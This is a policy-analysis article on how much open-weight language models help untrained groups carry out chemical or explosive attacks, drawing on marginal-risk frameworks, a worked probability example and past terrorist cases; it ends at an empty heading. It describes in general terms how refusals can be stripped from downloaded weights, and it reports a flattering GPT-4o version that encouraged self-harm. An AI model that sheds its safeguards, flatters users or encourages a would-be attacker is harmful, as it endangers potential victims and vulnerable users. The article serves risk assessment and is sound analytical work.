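# Open-weight AI models and small-scale terrorism: how much they help non-expert groups

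## What open-weight models, uplift and non-expert groups are

Open-weight AI models are language models that anyone can download and run. A language model is a computer program that responds to requests with text, using patterns in the very large body of writing it was trained on. That writing includes a lot of science, so a capable model can explain chemistry much as a textbook or tutor would. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether, and how much, free access to these models helps violent people without technical training carry out chemical or explosive attacks.

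Instructions for such attacks have circulated for decades, first in print and later online, and sceptics infer that one more source of them changes little. The usual reply is that a beginner who gets stuck can ask a model follow-up questions, which a manual doesn't allow. A model running on a private computer also requires no account, so no company sees the conversation, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, states that models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. It also reports that some experts still consider equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures serious obstacles. Much of the dispute is about whether a lack of information or these other obstacles are the main constraint on novices.

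### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Most developers keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. For this reason, "open source", as such models are often called, overstates how open they are. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues point out that developers have little means of enforcing one.

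A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The difference shows when something goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company put the old version back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set this beside OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. No comparable step could have undone that release. Hosting sites can take a file down, and this deters many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Release therefore runs in one direction, a point that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat as a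 defining feature of the problem. (Their framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.)

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect the models and test them for flaws, hospitals and small firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people who cannot afford to train a model can adapt one to their language or trade.

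Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, but running them requires computing equipment that few individuals own. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the risk of malicious modification comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A person with an ordinary computer can run smaller models, which generally contain less knowledge.

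Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the weights, mainly the trained habit of refusing certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, or staff and software that watch accounts for signs of abuse. The developer of a closed model can use all of these. Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards after release, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that doing so is quick and cheap. A modified model is a version from which someone has removed the trained refusals. Tse and colleagues note that skilled teams can alter a model once and republish it for everyone else, so users don't have to modify it themselves.

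### What a model knows and what it will say

Capability is what a model can produce if nothing restricts it. Willingness is how readily it produces the same thing on request. The word describes a trained tendency and doesn't imply intention. The two are easy to confuse because a user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have produced anything useful.

A model's knowledge and its refusals come largely from different stages of training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer trains the model on trillions of words and word fragments. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to research that Casper and colleagues review. In shorter later stages, the developer trains the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some of them. Removing the refusals undoes part of this later training but leaves the knowledge from pretraining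 roughly unchanged. A model with a poor grasp of chemistry will still have one after the change, so it will give poor answers to chemistry questions it used to decline.

Experiments with training data support this account, with some exceptions. Developers can filter material on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out whole scientific domains can give a model fairly durable protection, but filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, does not. Tse and colleagues write that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated". The results depend on how developers do the filtering, and OpenAI's researchers found one such filter ineffective in gpt-oss. New knowledge can also be trained into a published model, but that is a separate task that requires suitable data and engineering skill.

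This distinction affects how to read most of the evidence about AI and attacks. A model's refusal rate measures willingness, and for an open-weight model it describes only the version that the developer published. An exam score measures capability, but does not show whether a closed model would give users the knowledge being tested. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by the most that a capable person could get out of the weights, and a closed model by how it behaves with its safeguards in place.

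A model that is willing to answer a question can get it wrong. Leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates, and people without training are the least able to notice.

### Uplift, baseline and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of reaching an outcome, or the speed or reliability with which they reach it. It is measured against a baseline, which is what the same person could achieve with the means already available, such as search engines, manuals, contacts and other models. Marginal risk applies the same comparison to the decision to release a particular model. It is the risk that the release adds to the risk that exists without it.

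Researchers who measure uplift usually give one group of people a model and another group internet access alone, then set both the same task. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even publishing such a study might breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. The baseline matters as much as the task, because more than a billion people use AI by late 2026, and a comparison with internet search alone can overstate what another model would add for somebody who already has a chatbot.

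A highly capable model may still provide little uplift, because the user may already know what it could explain or face an obstacle that no explanation removes. The most discussed obstacle of the second kind is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and find hard to pass on in writing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is what practitioners could write down but generally do not. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as a trained hand or eye. "Communal" knowledge is held by a group of people who work together, and newcomers absorb it by joining the group.

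A model that exchanges text should be better at supplying the first kind than the other two. The evidence so far is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outscored 94% of the specialists tested on questions about troubleshooting virology procedures, which suggests that a fair amount of supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words. But the test only asked for answers, and nobody had to carry them out in a lab. Some current models can also advise over live video and audio, which makes them more like a teacher than a written manual is, though how much more is hard to judge from written tests.

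### The non-expert group

A non-expert group is one person or a few people with violent intent, little technical training, little money and no state support. These details matter because uplift depends on who receives the help. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. A non-expert group scores low on the first five. It may have plenty of time, but planning time varies greatly between plots. In American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five took ten days or less to plan, and nearly all ended within three years.

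Such groups typically spend far less than larger organisations. In the data that Zhang uses, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. An organisation of that size can divide the work among specialists and carry on after failures. A state programme also has permanent facilities, secure supplies, and institutions that preserve knowledge when individual scientists leave. For either of them, a language model would be one of many sources of advice.

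A trained chemist acting alone is harder to classify. Like a non-expert group, such a person has no organisation, little money and perhaps no contact with other extremists, but their prior knowledge changes what a model could contribute. Zhang considers a similar case, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, and argues that a model would do little to fill gaps in that person's knowledge, though it might help with planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an open debate over whether AI gives more help to experts working faster or to novices attempting something new.

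AI companies use the word "novice" for people with more training than this. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. OpenAI's novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Amazon says only that the person is not a subject-matter expert, and several developers don't describe an attacker. A company that finds uplift for "novices" may therefore have found it for science graduates, who can follow a technical answer and spot some of its mistakes. That result might not apply to people who left school with little chemistry.

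### Chemical, explosive and biological attacks

The three kinds of attack differ in how much harm they can do and how often they happen. An explosion or a chemical release injures people within its reach, and the amount of material limits the damage, though the worst bombings show that this limit can be high. A contagious disease can keep spreading without any further action by the attacker. Many biological agents are not contagious, but the few that are account for most of the concern. Roughly, the more harm a kind of attack can do, the rarer it is. Bombs have been a standard weapon of terrorism since the nineteenth century, chemical attacks by groups without state backing are much rarer, and biological attacks are rarer still.

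Physical attacks and failed plots eventually leave court files, financial records and witness testimony. Zhang observes that researchers can use these to reconstruct how the plotters prepared. There are many such cases for explosives, but so few for biological attacks that anyone estimating the biological risk has to rely on laboratory studies, tests of models and expert opinion.

Research on AI risks has focused mainly on the threats with the most severe worst cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singles out "pandemic-scale threats" in its discussion of biological and chemical security. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks biological threats above chemical ones, partly because of their virulence and capacity to disrupt society. Tests follow these priorities. Zhang lists four well-known automated tests for dangerous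 capabilities, of which two cover only biology, one covers only hacking, and the fourth, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, includes a chemistry portion.

Developers tend to report on biology and chemistry together, which makes the imbalance easy to miss. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a chapter on "Chemical & Biological" evaluation, but the capabilities it tests are biological. It still concludes that release was unlikely to add catastrophic risk in a category that includes chemical weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift study with human participants in biology but only a multiple-choice test in chemistry, and it acknowledges that a higher score on that test would not demonstrate the ability to make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by 2025 models were well ahead of PhD-level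 experts on open-ended biology questions, with chemistry catching up. It also found that people without a scientific background write better laboratory protocols with AI than with the internet alone, but those protocols were for recovering viruses.

This work rarely covers explosives. Company policies usually group weapons under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which excludes conventional bombs. Explosives are still worth studying, even if no attack would be catastrophic. Untrained people have built bombs without AI, so the baseline is higher than for CBRN weapons and a model has less room to raise it. But bombing attempts are also far more common, and a small uplift across many attempts could still kill people.

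## How to work out the difference a model makes

Someone who consults a model and then carries out an attack might have managed it anyway. The model's contribution is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Researchers therefore compare chances across groups of similar people:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it)

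Both chances have to refer to the same kind of people, the same goal and the same time limit. The time limit matters because a model that only saves time will raise the share of people who finish within a month, even if all of them would have finished within a year without it.

### Differences and ratios

Dividing the two chances instead of subtracting them gives a ratio, which can make a small increase look large or a large one look small. If a model raises a chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the ratio is ten, but 100,000 attempts would produce only nine more successes. Raising a chance from 20% to 25% gives a ratio of just 1.25 but adds five successes in every 100 attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

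The harm from each successful attack matters too. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would raise the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Its estimate of the expected deaths is around 100,000 a year, though this is very uncertain. The essay still concludes that the benefits of openness probably outweigh this harm. For bombs and chemical releases, an equally small difference would matter mainly if there were many attempts.

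### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a procedure for judging open-weight models. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone beginner and a state programme need separate analyses.
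2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist. For chemical and explosive attacks these would include controls on materials and ordinary police work.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk to that starting point. A model that repeats what Wikipedia offers adds none, and existing defences may already cover a new danger.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever risk is new.
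6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show added risk, though not that the studies were wrong. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had long used similar tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made such images much easier to produce and the available defences were weak. The seven kinds of misuse they surveyed did not include chemical or explosive attacks.

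The paper acknowledges that its framework cannot show whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. The framework also doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of. In a later critique, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with existing ones and with existing tools. They add that a comparison made on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because other people can train the model further. They propose deciding in advance what should trigger an evaluation of any changes.

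The blog post *marginal risk is bs* raises a more basic, moral objection. It compares AI developers to a laboratory that runs a 1% monthly risk of starting a pandemic, which would not be excused by learning that another laboratory is equally careless. The analogy works well for accidents, since each careless laboratory adds a separate chance of disaster, but less well for misuse, since a second source of identical advice may give an attacker nothing new. That claim about attackers is empirical and needs to be checked.

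### A worked example

Suppose an attack succeeds only if a group has usable information, obtains materials, has enough practical skill and stays undetected. Multiplying the chances of meeting each of these four conditions gives the chance of success. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Situation | Information | Materials | Practical skill | Staying undetected | Chance of success |
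|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Closed chatbots | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Open-weight model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Open-weight model that also helps with skill | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.4% |

Compared with no AI, the open-weight model in the third row adds 1.2 percentage points and multiplies the chance by 1.8. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, so it doesn't depend on the other three numbers, but the difference does. If the chance of getting materials were a tenth as high, the same improvement in information would add only 0.12 points. Even perfect information could not raise the overall chance above 3%, because the other obstacles would remain.

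If closed chatbots have already raised information to 0.8, the open-weight model adds only 0.3 points. A model that also doubled the figure for practical skill would add 3 points to the same baseline, ten times as much, if closed chatbots did not offer the same help. The difference a model makes therefore depends heavily on whether it can convey any tacit knowledge.

The number of attempts also matters. A hundred attempts produce 1.5 successes on average at a 1.5% success rate, and 2.7 at a 2.7% rate. If the model also led more people to try, raising the number of attempts to 150 with the rate still at 2.7%, the average would be about four. The extra people might be less able than those who would have tried anyway, which would lower the chance of success per attempt. But attempts that fail by this definition can still injure people.

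The table uses the same chance of staying undetected for people with closed and open models, although companies can monitor closed chatbots. If monitoring cut that chance from 0.5 to 0.4 for people who used closed chatbots, their chance of success would be 1.9%, and the open-weight model would add 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.3. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well monitoring works. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, because its safeguards can fail too.

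Researchers who attempt this with real data also start with a scenario without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating every number in that scenario from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement before estimating what language models change. The historical frequencies are very uncertain for rare kinds of attack.

### The objection that the information is already online

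Many sceptics would dispute the 0.5 in the first row. They argue that if anyone can find the relevant facts with a search engine, getting information was never much of an obstacle and a model can add little. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They add that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks.

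The objection assumes that if information exists, a particular person can use it. A beginner who searches for a technical subject finds sound material mixed with mistakes and hoaxes, and has no good way to tell them apart. A model can select the relevant parts and explain them at the beginner's level. This is the best-supported reply to the objection, but the supporting finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about speed. People who work faster don't necessarily succeed more often, and someone with months to spare may not need to save time.

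A model could help with practical skill as well as information, because users can ask it for help when something goes wrong. But it depends on the user's description of the problem, and a beginner may leave out the detail that matters or follow a correction that is wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

The remaining reply is that a chatbot may encourage someone who is wavering to persist by treating the plan as reasonable. The excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that a model can behave this way. In the worked example, encouragement would affect the number of attempts and not the figure for information, so the availability of instructions online does not rule out this effect. But extremist forums also encourage people, so the baseline should include them.

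At least one counter-terrorism benchmark compares chatbots' answers with web search results. This tests how well models select and explain information, but not whether they help people persist. Past cases of people who worked from manuals are a better guide to whether they lacked information or something else.

### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each one is the chance of meeting a condition given that the group has met the earlier ones. Averages across all groups usually don't satisfy this, because people who are good at finding and understanding technical information tend to be better at technical work too.

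Suppose that half of all groups are fairly able, with 0.8 for information and 0.35 for practical skill, and the other half are less able, with 0.2 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.2. With the other two numbers unchanged, the able groups succeed 4.2% of the time and the less able ones 0.15% of the time. The overall success rate is therefore about 2.2%, not the 1.5% calculated from the averages.

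If a model then raises information to 0.9 for everyone, the overall chance becomes 2.7%, as before, but the uplift is only about 0.5 points, less than half the figure from the simple calculation. This is because the people with the skill to use the information mostly had it already. Both kinds of group gain 0.5 points, which is more than a fourfold increase for the less able groups and an increase of one eighth for the able ones. A study that reported only ratios would make the risk appear to come mainly from the less able groups.

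Dependence can also make the simple calculation understate the uplift. Someone who understands a task may make fewer practical mistakes, so better information may raise the figure for skill too. A Bayesian network, a model that specifies which probabilities depend on which others, can account for such links. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one to compare computer crime with and without AI, a field with far more incidents to learn from than chemical terrorism.

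The calculation also follows only one kind of attack, while a group can change its plans. A group that cannot meet the conditions for a chemical attack may turn to something simpler, so a low chance of success in the table doesn't mean a low chance of harm. The model could increase harm by making an ambitious attack possible, or reduce it by leading a group to give up a simple attack that would probably have worked for an ambitious one that probably won't. The difference that matters is the harm the group would do with the model, by any method, minus the harm it would do without it, and no study of a single task can measure that difference.

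### Which baseline to use

Suppose open-weight models already on the market had raised information to 0.88. A new model that raised it to 0.9 would then add 0.06 points. The same model adds 0.3 points compared with closed chatbots and 1.2 points compared with a world without AI. All three figures are correct, but each uses a different baseline.

Comparing a model with search engines alone, as studies with human participants usually do, shows what AI as a whole has changed but little about the effect of a single release. Comparing it with closed chatbots isolates the effect of publishing the weights. The result depends on how much those chatbots actually help violent people, which may be much less than they could. The essay on when to oppose open releases assumes that closed models have high-quality safeguards, which makes open models look worse. If those safeguards are easy to get around,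 the difference shrinks. Casper and colleagues still list the added risk of open over closed models as an unknown.

Developers of open-weight models tend to compare a new model with what anyone can already download. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the company's model with open and closed models that were already available. It gives extra weight to the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology, on the grounds that a developer can do little after an open release. That reasoning is open to question, because being unable to undo a release is also a reason to leave a larger margin for error. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) mainly asks whether the company's Inkling models would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. But it calls a finding that they would not "important but not sufficient",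 and also considers whether Inkling might make harmful capabilities easier to use.

That extra check is sensible, because models with the same test scores are not always interchangeable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a developer could relax its model's safeguards without changing the risk of misuse, given that a rival's equally capable model is less guarded. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. A beginner may use the best-known model. Strictly, the baseline should be what non-expert groups actually use, and there is little data on that.

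Company policies have not settled how to judge the difference a model makes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts marginal risk as heightened when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", but does not specify which tools it means. Williams and colleagues found that, of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. Meta's framework went further and reserved its critical threshold for cases in which a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If that test is read literally, the model in the worked example could never meet it, however many attempts there were, because some attacks succeed without the model.

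### Small steps that add up

A baseline that includes the latest models changes whenever someone releases a new one. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta released what it calls the most capable American open-weight model on 15 October 2026, and that Reflection AI released the weights of its model Beam the next day. Comparisons that Reflection made during testing could not have included Meta's weights, which Meta had not yet published.

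Suppose every developer accepts an increase of up to 0.5 points over the models already available. Four successive releases raise information from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9. Each adds 0.3 points, which is within the limit, but together they add 1.2 points, which no developer would have accepted in one step. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that total risk could rise undetected across the industry.

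As long as models improve only information, the chance in the worked example cannot pass 3%, however many releases there are. That ceiling no longer holds if later models begin to help with practical skill. The risks from simultaneous releases also do not always add up. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that ten companies each adding 1% in a month would add 10% altogether, but an attacker would gain only once from ten models that offered the same help. The post's author conceded in the comments that simple addition can mislead when the risks of different projects overlap.

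Letting companies relax their safeguards because a rival has weak ones also creates a bad incentive, since the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, tried to limit this by requiring the company to remain more protective than the rival and to announce any change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies could behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

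One remedy is to keep a fixed reference point, such as the world before modern AI, alongside the moving one, and to limit the total risk. Other industries set such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The standard does not loosen when another airline has a crash. But a limit on total risk requires an estimate of that risk, which Williams and colleagues consider harder to obtain than a comparison between models. It also does not settle what a single developer should do once other companies' models have brought the total risk up to the limit. Holding back one more equivalent model might then prevent very little harm, while releasing it would still bring most of the usual benefits.

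## What earlier attacks show about written instructions and practical skill

The first row of the worked example, the one without AI, used invented numbers. Attackers worked from manuals and websites for decades before chatbots existed, and their record gives some idea of what realistic numbers would be. That record is most complete for bombs. For chemical weapons, it consists of a few well-documented programmes and some scattered plots, most of which ended in arrests.

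### Manuals in print and online

After a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995, Congress asked the Attorney General how easily the public could find bomb-making instructions and how often criminals used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them, even though most households did not yet have an internet connection. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and similar weapons. The FBI's explosives unit held a collection of 48 underground titles, and a single website listed more than 110 texts.

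The evidence that suspects used such instructions was weaker. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had taken from the internet. The department did not say how many investigations found no such instructions, so the share that did is unknown. Owning a manual also does not prove that a suspect relied on it, although the department treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence. A few cases were clearer. In one, a suspect admitted copying a device from a published account of an earlier crime.

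The FBI had also counted an almost fourfold rise in bombing incidents between 1984 and 1994. The department acknowledged that it had "no empirical data" on what part of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. Much of the rise happened before the web was in general use. It would be similarly difficult to attribute a later rise in plots to chatbots.

Finding and following these instructions did not make everyone competent, and some readers hurt themselves. The department described two boys, aged 11 and 14, who were badly burned while following directions from the internet, and a newsgroup user who complained of nearly losing both arms.

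Congress eventually made teaching or distributing such information punishable by up to 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The law applies only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. Publishing a manual for unknown readers generally falls outside the law, so the texts that the department had counted remained part of the baseline.

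### How convicted terrorists learned

For *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues collected public records on 223 jihadist and extreme-right offenders who were convicted in British courts or died carrying out an attack in Britain between 1990 and 2014. Of these offenders, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, as had 76% of those in cases since 2012. Across the whole group, 32% had used online material to prepare for an attack, one in ten had used it to get past a particular obstacle in their planning, and 22% had attended a terrorist training site.

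The coders entered "no" whenever their sources did not mention a behaviour, so the true shares are probably higher. But half of the convictions were for supporting activities such as raising money, and only 14% related to a completed attack, so the 54% is not the share of attackers who learned to make a weapon online.

Within the sample, plotters who chose bombs had 3.34 times the odds of having learned online compared with other plotters, while those who chose arson or unarmed assault were less likely to have done so. People looked for instructions when their plan required them. Those who learned online also had 4.39 times the odds of meeting fellow extremists in person, and plotters who had been to training camps were more likely to have learned online as well. Websites mostly added to human contact rather than replacing it, and Gill and colleagues describe cases conducted entirely online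 as rare.

The evidence on people acting alone is less clear. In the paper's results, lone actors had 2.64 times the odds of learning online compared with members of a cell, but its abstract says the reverse, so that number should be given little weight. An earlier study that Gill and colleagues summarise found that 46% of 119 lone actors had learned part of their attack method from online sources. A follow-up found that lone actors had come to use the internet more, but that the internet had not increased their numbers. The internet's spread is the closest thing to a precedent for chatbots. It made information much easier to get and changed how people learned, apparently without changing how many of them tried to carry out attacks. Neither study measured whether those who tried became more likely to succeed.

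### What reading leaves out

The researcher Michael Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officers. The resulting National Institute of Justice article, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), uses the Greek word *techne* for technical knowledge that a manual or an instructor can set out in steps. It uses another Greek word, *métis*, for the practical know-how that people develop by doing something repeatedly, which varies from place to place. *Métis* overlaps with tacit knowledge but also includes skills such as speaking the local language and living somewhere without attracting attention.

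Kenney's main example compares two British cases. In 2005 four men bombed London's transport system, killing 52 people and themselves. In 2007 a group that included medical doctors tried to carry out car bombings in London and Glasgow and failed. Kenney attributes the difference to bomb-making skill, which the doctors lacked and the less educated men of 2005 had. Gill and colleagues add that the 2007 attackers had researched methods online. Higher education and written instructions together were not enough in that case. But two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so the comparison shows the value of training over reading more clearly than it shows that education is useless.

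Attackers build that skill through practice, which neighbours and police may notice. Kenney's article describes militants who put off live practice until the last day of a course for this reason, and learned less as a result. The worked example used separate numbers for practical skill and staying undetected, but Kenney's evidence suggests that raising the first tends to lower the second, at least where the police are alert.

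Kenney (2010) drew on the same distinction in *Beyond the Internet* and concluded that the internet was of limited value as a source of operational knowledge. Kenney studied manuals, videos and forums, which don't answer questions the way a chatbot does. The objection still applies to chatbots, because reading advice is not practice, however well the advice fits the question. But some of the know-how that Kenney's militants lacked was local, and a non-expert group planning an attack in its own country usually has that already. Such a group mostly lacks technical skill.

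### Chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo had the tens of millions of dollars already mentioned, its own premises, and recruits with scientific training, far more than a non-expert group could expect to have. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. The agency and many histories give 13 dead for the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) puts the current toll at 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

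In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen takes Aum as proof that even scientists with money could not build a true weapon of mass destruction. That is fair if the standard is mass death, and the sect did fail relative to its ambitions and budget. But its attack killed 14 people and injured thousands, which is very serious by the standard of ordinary terrorism.

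Aum also tried biological weapons, with less success. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, studied the sect and judged chemical weapons more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone "appropriately trained" in chemistry can follow a recipe. Aum had members with that training, which a non-expert group by definition lacks.

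Groups that controlled territory did no better. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs containing chlorine between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network responsible, told Bergen that the victims were dying from the blasts, not the chlorine. The Islamic State, which grew out of that group, used crude chlorine devices dozens of times and produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen judges that its chemical weapons were not much more sophisticated than its predecessor's.

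The people behind plots involving ricin, a plant toxin, more closely resemble the non-expert group. According to the US Department of Justice, four members of an American anti-tax group began work on ricin in 1991 after learning the process from a pamphlet, and the FBI arrested them while they were still discussing targets. Bergen lists later cases in Britain in 2003, Cologne in 2018 and the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025. None of these plots led to an attack.

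These plots support a narrower conclusion than Bergen's, which is that such weapons fail in terrorists' hands, because arrests ended several of the plots and nobody can know what would have followed. In at least two other cases, the men had the toxin. Border officials stopped one as he tried to enter Canada in 1993, and a British court convicted another of producing it in 2010. The absence of deaths therefore reflects detection as well as lack of skill. Estimating how much written instructions can help requires separating these two obstacles, which is often impossible from the public record.

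### Simpler attacks

Meanwhile, attackers with no technical preparation killed as many people or more. The figures for the American attacks below come from Bergen.

| Attack | Attackers | Method | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 8 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 14 |
| Letters in the United States, 2001 | A government biological weapons researcher, according to the FBI | Anthrax | 5 |
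| Orlando, 2016 | One man with no training from a terrorist group | Firearms | 49 |
| Manhattan, 2017 | One man | Vehicle | 8 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | One man | Vehicle | 14 |

The table lists well-known attacks rather than a representative sample, so it makes simple methods look deadlier than they usually are. The car attack in Charlottesville in 2017, for instance, killed one person. The table also leaves out injuries, and counting them would put Tokyo far ahead. Still, one untrained man with firearms killed more people in Orlando than Aum did in both of its sarin attacks.

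Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a 2026 article also for the Combating Terrorism Center, that terrorists generally prefer what is cheap, available and reliable. They think attackers rarely use chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely because these are difficult to make and use. They draw on two published checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, and acknowledge that nobody has tested either one. The preference is not in much doubt, but attackers might avoid these weapons because they are difficult, as the three argue, or because an easier method already does what they want. If the second explanation is right, making chemical weapons easier would change attackers' choices less than the first implies.

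Gill and colleagues describe a follow-up study which found that lone actors outside the United States were more likely to learn from online sources, possibly because guns are easier to get in the United States. Instructions for making explosives, whether from a manual or a model, may matter more in countries with strict gun laws.

### The case for tacit knowledge as the main barrier

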